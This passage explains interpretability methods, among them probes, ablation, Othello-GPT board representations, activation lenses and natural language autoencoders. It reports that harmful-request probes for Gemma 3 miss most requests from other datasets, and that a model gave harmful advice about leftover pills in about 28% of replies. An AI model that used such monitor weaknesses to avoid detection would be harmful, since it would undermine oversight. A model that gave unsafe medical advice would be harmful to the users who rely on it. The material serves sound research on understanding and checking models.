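A reasonable objection to control tasks is that a high score on them partly reflects what the network contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads properties by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that random tags depend only on word identity, which the vectors do contain. Low selectivity is therefore better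 understood as a warning that memorisation could explain the result than as proof.

A control also rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. Barez and colleagues are therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the layer genuinely encodes the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that random tags suit properties of words, but that it is less clear what control to use for whole sentences. Researchers now sometimes design controls for a particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes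 beat this control in all 50 cases, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another approach is to ask how well the input alone would do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets a floor, which is the score a simple classifier gets from surface features such as short strings of letters or words, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

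$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor is 0.80 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.90 covers half the gap. Garg applied this comparison to published probes, used in a dashboard, that read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier given only the text scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents them.

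Even a probe that passes all these checks may read something the network never uses. In his review, Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained networks on data where a property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Other studies in the review tried changing the activations, with mixed results. In one, adjusting them with a probe improved a language model's subject-verb agreement on sentences designed to test it. In another, removing properties that were easy to read did not necessarily do much harm.

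### The board inside Othello-GPT

A low score is just as easy to misread. The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

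In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. They never gave it the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

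"Emergent World Representations" describes probes trained to tell, from the activations of a network that predicts Othello moves, whether each square is black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they got on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with around 25% on the untrained network. The paper concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

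To test whether the network used this representation, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

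A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

A little algebra shows how the labels can make such a difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. Suppose a layer stores m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe for "black" then has the form am + bt + c, and it has to be positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones:

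- Black's turn, black disc: a + b + c > 0
- White's turn, black disc: −a − b + c > 0
- Black's turn, white disc: −a + b + c < 0
- White's turn, white disc: a − b + c < 0

Adding the first two gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no linear probe can get all four right. A probe for "mine" needs only m. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour, which is why the first team's larger probes succeeded.

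So the linear probe failed because of the property it was trained to predict. People watching a game would label the pieces black or white, but the network plays both sides and takes each move from the mover's point of view. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In their hypothetical example, a network that calculates gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, even though it is linear in squared distance.

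The choice of concept also changes what a reader would predict. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one direction to the residual stream. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. The same addition makes a disc black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a reader who thought the direction meant "black" would be wrong about half the time.

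According to Garg, a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores every later colour change is right about 80% of the time. The linear black-or-white probe scores lower in that comparison, at 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence about whether the network tracks captures. For "mine" and "yours", this baseline is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%.

If a linear probe fails but a larger one succeeds, it is worth trying other versions of the concept before concluding that the representation is complicated. Even if both fail, the network may still represent the information in terms nobody has tried.

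### How much of a board model is it?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account as two steps: the network updates its representation of the board, then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end. Changing the board representation still changed the network's late-game predictions, so it seems to use the board alongside some simpler method. When few empty squares are left, for instance, most of them may be legal moves anyway.

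*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likewise describes the network as having a world model but also relying on brittle heuristics, so the board only partly explains its behaviour. One such heuristic could be "if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, count them as belonging to whoever played A4". This rule is often right, but the move at A4 may have captured discs in another direction.

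Other researchers have tested networks' behaviour without probes. If a network tracks the board, it should make the same predictions after any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found that a network trained on random games did well on this test, while one trained on championship games failed to treat most such pairs alike. Li and colleagues' probes had also been less accurate on their championship network, where the lowest error rate was 9.4%.

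*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned an Othello network to output the board. The network often got the board wrong, but got enough of it right to give the correct legal moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them.

On the other side, Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without labelled examples. The interventions are still the best evidence, because they show that the board representation affects the predictions. "Othello-GPT tracks the board and uses it to choose moves" fairly describes the network trained on random games, provided it comes with a warning about late positions, but it would be a poor description of the network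 trained on championship games.

### When the data change

Natural language varies far more than Othello games, which follow fixed rules, and probes can fail on text unlike their training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports on probes that detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 3 models. On the 4-billion-parameter model, one probe correctly classified 99.6% of new requests from the same source as its training data. It detected only 29.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 34.2% in AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. On the 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 100% on requests from the original source but 16.5% on HarmBench. The paper suggests that the probes had learned patterns of wording instead of harmfulness.

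Probes for whether a statement is true have held up better. Garg rechecked some probes from 2023 that were trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers. A text-only classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99 on those statements, so the probes' high scores there were little evidence that they tracked truth. But on statements about Spanish–English translations, the text-only classifier dropped to chance (0.49) while the probes still scored up to 0.97. A probe may therefore track truth even if wording alone predicts its training labels, but showing that it does requires a test on different material.

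A probe can also score lower on new data because the new data is harder. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several imaginary studies and probed for an intermediate quantity they needed. On a new mix of studies, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but these studies were noisier, and the best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. As a share of the distance from the floor to the best possible score, the probe's score rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the representation got worse. The same explanation would apply to the harmful-request probes only if the new requests were also harder to recognise as harmful, and there is no obvious reason to think they were.

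### Probes and SAE features

An SAE feature could do the same job as a probe if it matches the property. The SAE is trained without the labels, so it can't fit their quirks. This advantage shrinks when someone tries 16,384 features on a labelled dataset and keeps the best one, because the choice then depends on the labels and the feature may respond to the wording of that dataset.

In the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAEs had no advantage over logistic regression on named properties, but SAE features might still help researchers check a finished probe. If the features most aligned with a "harmful request" direction respond to question marks or to the phrase "how to", the researcher can test on new data whether the probe relies on those cues.

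### What to show beside a reading

A display that says "harmful request: 0.93" invites people to believe more than the probe can support. To form a sound belief, they need to know:

- what counted as a "yes" in the labels, with a borderline example
- how often the probe was right on new inputs from the same source and from a different one
- how well a text-only classifier and a control task scored
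- whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the output, which takes a separate test

For the Gemma probe, a caption could read: "This probe correctly classified 99.6% of new requests from the collection it was trained on, but only 29.5% of harmful requests from HarmBench. We have not tested whether the model uses this signal." Readers will then know not to take a low reading as a sign of safety.

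The number also needs explaining, because a reading of 0.93 usually doesn't mean a 93% chance that the request is harmful. Suppose half of the training requests were harmful and the probe's probabilities were accurate on them. A reading of 0.93 then means odds of about 13 to 1. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful where people use the display, the odds fall by a factor of 999 to about 0.013 to 1, a chance of about 1.3%. It would be safer to replace the probability with a comparison, such as "higher than 98 in 100 harmless requests".

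## Testing what a unit does to the output

Like a probe, a unit can track something without affecting the output, as neuron A does in the toy network. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see what happens to the output.

### Why readers assume that a unit matters

Suppose a unit's ten strongest exemplars all show snow. The network might use the unit to recognise ski resorts or to rule out beaches, or the unit might have almost no effect on later layers. The photographs fit all three possibilities, but most readers will probably think of the ski resorts.

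In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest that people treat single units as responsible for distinct parts of a network's behaviour because they can picture a single unit but not a space with thousands of dimensions. A vivid image can also give people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not it is accurate. Names such as "snow detector" probably add to the problem because they sound like descriptions of the unit's function.

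### Changing one activation

The main tests differ in the value they set the unit to. The table shows each test applied to neuron C on the input (2, 1), with the first number of the final stream as the output.

| Test | New value of C | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2 |
| Mean ablation, if C averages 2 over a dataset | 2 | 4 |
| Patching in C's value from the input (2, 3) | 7 | 9 |
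| Steering, by adding 10 | 13 | 15 |

Neuron C contributes 3 to the output according to zero ablation, but only 1 according to mean ablation. Zero ablation compares C with an inactive neuron, while mean ablation compares it with a neuron fixed at C's average value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two as different doses of one intervention, so a report of an ablation should always give the replacement value.

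Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing a unit's activation with its average (mean ablation) damaged their image networks more than replacing it with zero (zero ablation). A likely reason is that zero is a common activation after a ReLU, while the average can be a value the unit rarely takes. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the unit's activation on a randomly chosen input. The result then depends on which input is chosen, so researchers need to average over many inputs.

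Patching also copies a value from another run, but the researcher picks an input that differs in one known respect and checks whether the output moves towards that input's output. The toy network outputs 10 on (2, 3). Copying only C's value from that run moves the output from 5 to 9, so C accounts for four of the five points of difference. Neuron B, which is active only on (2, 3), accounts for the other point. This supports a claim about C's role in the difference between these two inputs, but other pairs could give a different split.

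Steering shows how a unit can affect the output when someone changes its activation. That is the right evidence for someone who wants to control the network, but unit C's activation might never reach 13 on a real input. The Othello-GPT edits were more convincing than most steering because the rules of the game determined exactly which moves should become legal after each edit.

### Removing trees and adding doors

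In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran ablations on a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of place. They set each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero in turn, and ranked the units by how much this reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places. The top four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

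| Units kept | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. The team ranked the units on training images and measured these accuracies on different images, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images.

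This is strong evidence that the network relies mainly on a few units to recognize each class. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because the team chose the units by their effect and only then looked at what they respond to. A reader who knows only that a unit responds to snow can't be sure that it matters for recognizing ski resorts.

In its second experiment, the team used labels to choose the units. From an image generator that produces pictures of churches, it picked the 20 units whose activations best matched the trees in those pictures. Setting these units to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so it is fair to say that these units help to produce trees, but too strong to say that they alone produce them.

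Setting 20 door units to high activations added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the building. Doors appeared most easily where there had been a window, and almost never appeared in the sky or on trees. An accurate mental model of these units therefore has to include the context in which they work.

### Selectivity and importance

It would be convenient if the units that are easiest to describe were also the most important. Morcos and colleagues tested this using class selectivity, which they define as

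$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_−max is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on ski resorts and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured the damage to the network's overall performance. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity for one class barely predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though early layers accounted for most of this effect. They concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity only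 for whole classes, not for features such as fur or snow.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed with the measurements but objected to the use of overall accuracy. In a 365-class network, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points.

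Zhou and colleagues found that selectivity did predict importance when they measured importance as a unit's largest effect on any class. Taking the largest of 365 effects is a generous measure, but they also found that removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by over 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. So selectivity is a fairly good guide to whether a unit matters for at least one class, even though it is a poor guide to whether the unit matters overall.

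*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned to work with them present. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks did not need selectivity, and some performed better with less of it. This finding is about networks in general, and a particular network may still depend on the selective units it has.

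To avoid such confusion, Leavitt and Morcos recommend hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. They call the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function very weak, because no result would count against it. Predicting that feature-selective neurons exist is only slightly better. A strong hypothesis specifies the feature, the inputs on which accuracy should fall, and an alternative. For the fur unit, it might read: "Setting this unit to zero will lower accuracy on long-haired dogs more than on cars, and more than setting a random unit to zero would. If the network instead relies on a direction spread over many units, removing that direction will lower accuracy more."

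### When two units supply the same signal

Even if that experiment found no damage, the network might still use the unit. Suppose two units, U and V, are both 1 on pictures with fur and 0 on all others. A later layer adds them, caps the sum at 1, and outputs "fur" if the result is above 0.5.

When the picture shows fur, removing either U or V alone leaves a sum of 1, so the answer doesn't change. A researcher who tests one unit at a time will measure no effect from either and may conclude that neither matters, yet removing both takes the sum from 2 to 0 and changes the answer. Testing every pair would reveal this, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and if the network had three copies of the signal, removing two would still leave the answer unchanged.

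Patching can identify redundant units that removal cannot, if it adds a signal where it is missing. Copying U's value of 1 into the network's run on a picture without fur raises the sum from 0 to 1, and the network outputs "fur". Copying V's value has the same effect.

Ablations are even harder to interpret in language models because other parts of the model can change in response. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer while a model recalls a fact makes another attention layer increase its effect, which partly hides the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate on ordinary text, even when only a single attention head is removed, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy. A small effect after ablation is therefore only weak evidence that a component does little in the intact network.

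### States that real inputs never produce

Removing U can also put the network in a state that never occurs on real pictures, where U and V are always equal. In that state, U is 0 and V is 1. Suppose the network also had a neuron W that computes ReLU(V − U) and subtracts its activation from the result. W would be inactive on every real picture, so nobody would notice it, but removing U would activate it whenever V is 1.

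| Change to a picture with fur | U | V | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove U | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

U now looks essential and V looks useless, although they do the same thing on every real picture. The ablation has measured W, which the network never uses. Removing both units avoids this problem because a real picture without fur also gives U = 0 and V = 0.

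*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions can easily produce unnatural states. Suppose all natural activation vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore unnatural, even though both numbers came from real runs. The paper also found unnatural vectors in real networks after several common interventions, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate hidden pathways like W.

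Steering in a straight line can have the same problem if the natural vectors form a curve. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on a circle of radius 1, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is well inside it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along the curve instead.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted misleading hidden pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions worked through them. On one task, choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that", two common measures of how far a changed vector lies from natural ones did worse than chance at finding the misleading interventions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar check, in which the changed vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original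 length, about the same as the natural variation. Such a check makes general disruption unlikely but, given Liu and Chen's result, can't rule out a hidden pathway.

A better check holds every later neuron within its normal range and measures how much of the effect disappears. This worked well unless the planted pathway used an unusual combination of individually normal activations. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task, but Liu and Chen had barred the search for those interventions from using the genuine direction. The bigger danger is searching automatically for whatever change produces the expected answer. Such a search often found planted pathways when they were available.

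### Describing a unit by its effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to describe units in language models by their effects on the output instead of the inputs that activate them.

VocabProj compares the unit's output direction v with the weights the model uses to score each possible next token:

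$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm rescales the unit's direction, and multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of weights per token, gives each token a score. For example, if we skip the rescaling and the direction is (1, 2), a token "war" with weights (0.5, 2) scores 4.5, and a token "peace" with weights (1, −1) scores −1. A language model then describes what the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens have in common. The scoring takes a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out anything later layers do with the unit's contribution. TokenChange includes those layers by setting the unit to a high activation on 32 random texts and recording which tokens' scores change most.

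To test whether a description captured a unit's effect on the output, the team steered the model with that unit and with two random units, then asked a language model to pick the texts that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from exemplars led to the right choice 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Descriptions from exemplars were better at predicting inputs. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of them passed a simple input test, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both the input and output tests.

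Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared exemplar and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand:

- In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar.
- In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together. One feature was active on competitive business and finance texts and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".
- In another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description.
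- In 13%, there was no clear connection. One feature was active on notable places and organisations but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose.

The comparison used descriptions that had passed both tests, so these differences are not just the result of failed descriptions. Someone who knew only which inputs activate the "trade war" feature would not expect steering with it to produce text about war.

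Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate seemingly "dead" SAE features, which were inactive on an entire dataset. Prompts based on these descriptions activated 62% of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those tested in MLP layers. Both methods describe effects through the model's vocabulary, so they work much less well for features such as those that track a token's position.

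### Describing both sides of a group

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar estimates, and language models write separate input and output descriptions for each group.

On eight groups that researchers had put together by hand, the automatic input descriptions scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 versus 0.78), and the automatic output descriptions scored higher (0.81 versus 0.65). However, the method kept the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring, so this isn't a fair comparison.

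Ablation gives a better test. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Most groups of units had little effect when removed individually. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. A reader could have predicted both changes, at least roughly, from the labels.

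Labels did worse in a second case, where a hurried user asks which of five leftover pills to take. The model gave harmful advice in about 28% of replies. The team zeroed or doubled the activations of groups of neurons and collected 50 replies for each change.

| Label of the group | Harmful replies, group set to zero | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
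| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, but the other two do not. The model gave less harmful advice without "medication safety deflection" and more without "unsafe pill advice framing", the opposite of what a reader would expect from the labels. This may be because the estimates behind the labels cover only the first token of the reply, and the harmful advice comes later.

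A display can prevent this mistake by showing the measured effect next to the label: "With these 23 neurons set to zero, none of 50 replies contained harmful advice, compared with about 28% normally."

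## Translating whole activations into text

The methods described so far all need someone to choose a unit or property first, and they show nothing about what that choice leaves out. Other tools put a whole activation vector into words. Their output is much easier to read than a list of units, but readers can easily believe it when it is false.

### Reading a vector in the network's own vocabulary

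VocabProj uses the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that a single unit promotes. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a whole residual stream vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, but the model itself applies this matrix only to the final residual stream vector, so the logit lens assumes that earlier layers store information in the same format as the last one.

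The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first estimates what the remaining layers usually do to the vector. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the calculation as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

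where h_{ℓ,t} is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, N is the model's final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix. J_ℓ is a table of slopes. It records how much each number in the final vector changes when a number in layer ℓ changes slightly, averaged over many texts and over the same and later positions t'.

In a made-up vector (1, 2), the first number is the score for "black" and the second is the score for "white". The logit lens ranks "white" first. If the later layers add twice the second number to the first and then halve the second, J turns (1, 2) into (5, 1), so the J-lens ranks "black" first. Because J is an average, the readout can be wrong for a text on which the later layers behave unusually.

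Both lenses list single tokens, but many concepts take several. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an unfinished sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The sentence should end with "event horizon", and the model has to infer that the object is a black hole to complete it. In layer 24 the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but a reader who sees only that word can't tell whether it refers to a black hole or just the color.

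Concept Lens has the model complete the listed tokens into phrases, with the original sentence in context. It then puts each phrase in a fixed prompt, records the phrase's effect on the activations of a neutral sentence about Paris, and ranks the phrases by how well this effect matches the original vector. In tests on five models, with 2,400 sentences that each depended on an unstated concept, the concept reached the top ten in at least one middle layer 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a related lens. The rate was 21.7% for a method that uses a fixed list of concepts.

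When the team added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the phrase ranked in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases. Most failures therefore happened because the search never proposed the phrase, so a concept's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

The readout can also show information missing from the model's answer. In one example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one consistent and one with contradictory statements. Concept Lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one.

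### Asking questions about an activation

A question-answering decoder is a language model that receives an activation vector and a question, and answers in words. For example, a user can ask what language the text is in or whether the model is aware of being tested.

To train a decoder, researchers need activations for which they already know the answer to some question. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's method, LatentQA, used conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example from their data in which a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The decoder receives an activation from this conversation and is asked how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that the assistant presents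 paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles. They added classification tasks and prediction of the surrounding text to the training, and found that this improved the answers. The predictive concept decoders of Huang, Choi and colleagues first reduce the activation to a small number of learned concepts, so the answer can depend only on those.

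Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several decoders for Claude Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA data. Decoders first trained to turn activations into text did better than those trained on questions alone. Training the decoder first to reproduce up to 50 of the preceding tokens often worked as well as a method that used much more compute.

But simple changes to the wording of a question shifted scores by about 10%. One decoder invented a story about memorable brand names when asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks. The team used a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. A more basic problem is that the question itself is a clue. If a user asks whether the model took someone to be Russian, the decoder can guess a plausible answer without using the activation.

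Test scores for these tools need a baseline for the same reason. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) cites earlier work showing that many of the benchmark tasks can be solved without the network's activations.

### An autoencoder with text in the middle

In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method called the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation vector into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. The method needs no questions or known answers. An NLA resembles an SAE, but it uses a short text instead of a list of feature activations.

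1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation vector h at one position. For most of their tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Rescale h and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, writes an explanation z of four or five snippets.
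3. Give z to the reconstructor, which sees neither h nor the original text. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from, with a learned linear map at the end that produces a vector AR(z).
4. Measure how far AR(z) is from h.

The loss and the reported score are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

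where h̄ is the average activation vector and FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If both vectors have length 1, their squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. An average cosine of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.2. If always guessing the average vector gives a loss of 0.6, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

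An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation vector in place of a word. The team therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the last token, rather than summarising the text literally. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activation vectors at that token, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this warm-up, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4.

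The two models are then trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the error can't pass back through sampled words. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each vector and receives a higher reward for those with a smaller error. If three explanations have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes explanations like the third more likely and those like the first less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the warmed-up verbalizer helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

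This loss does not reward true statements. The team checked whether the verbalizer was encoding information in odd wording by paraphrasing explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the text's ordinary meaning.

The explanations also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions about the input, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

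The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Explaining each vector then takes about 500 tokens of output, and the team considers it impractical to explain every position in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Editing the text to change a rhyme

If an explanation captures something the model uses, researchers should be able to change the model's behaviour by changing the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

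The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction Δ. They then added this direction to the model's own activation vector at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

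The fraction scales Δ to length 1, so α alone sets the strength. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and α = 0.5 adds a step of length 2.5. If the reconstructions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), then Δ is (0.2, −0.2) and h moves to about (4.8, 2.2).

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The team reports that steering succeeded only about half the time overall, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation vector with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

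This is fairly good evidence that the activation at the line break carries information about the coming rhyme. It doesn't support the rest of the explanation, which mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" heading and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations. The resulting direction produced more odd answers than a random direction, even though the edit added no word for "odd". However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

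### From odd replies to faulty training data

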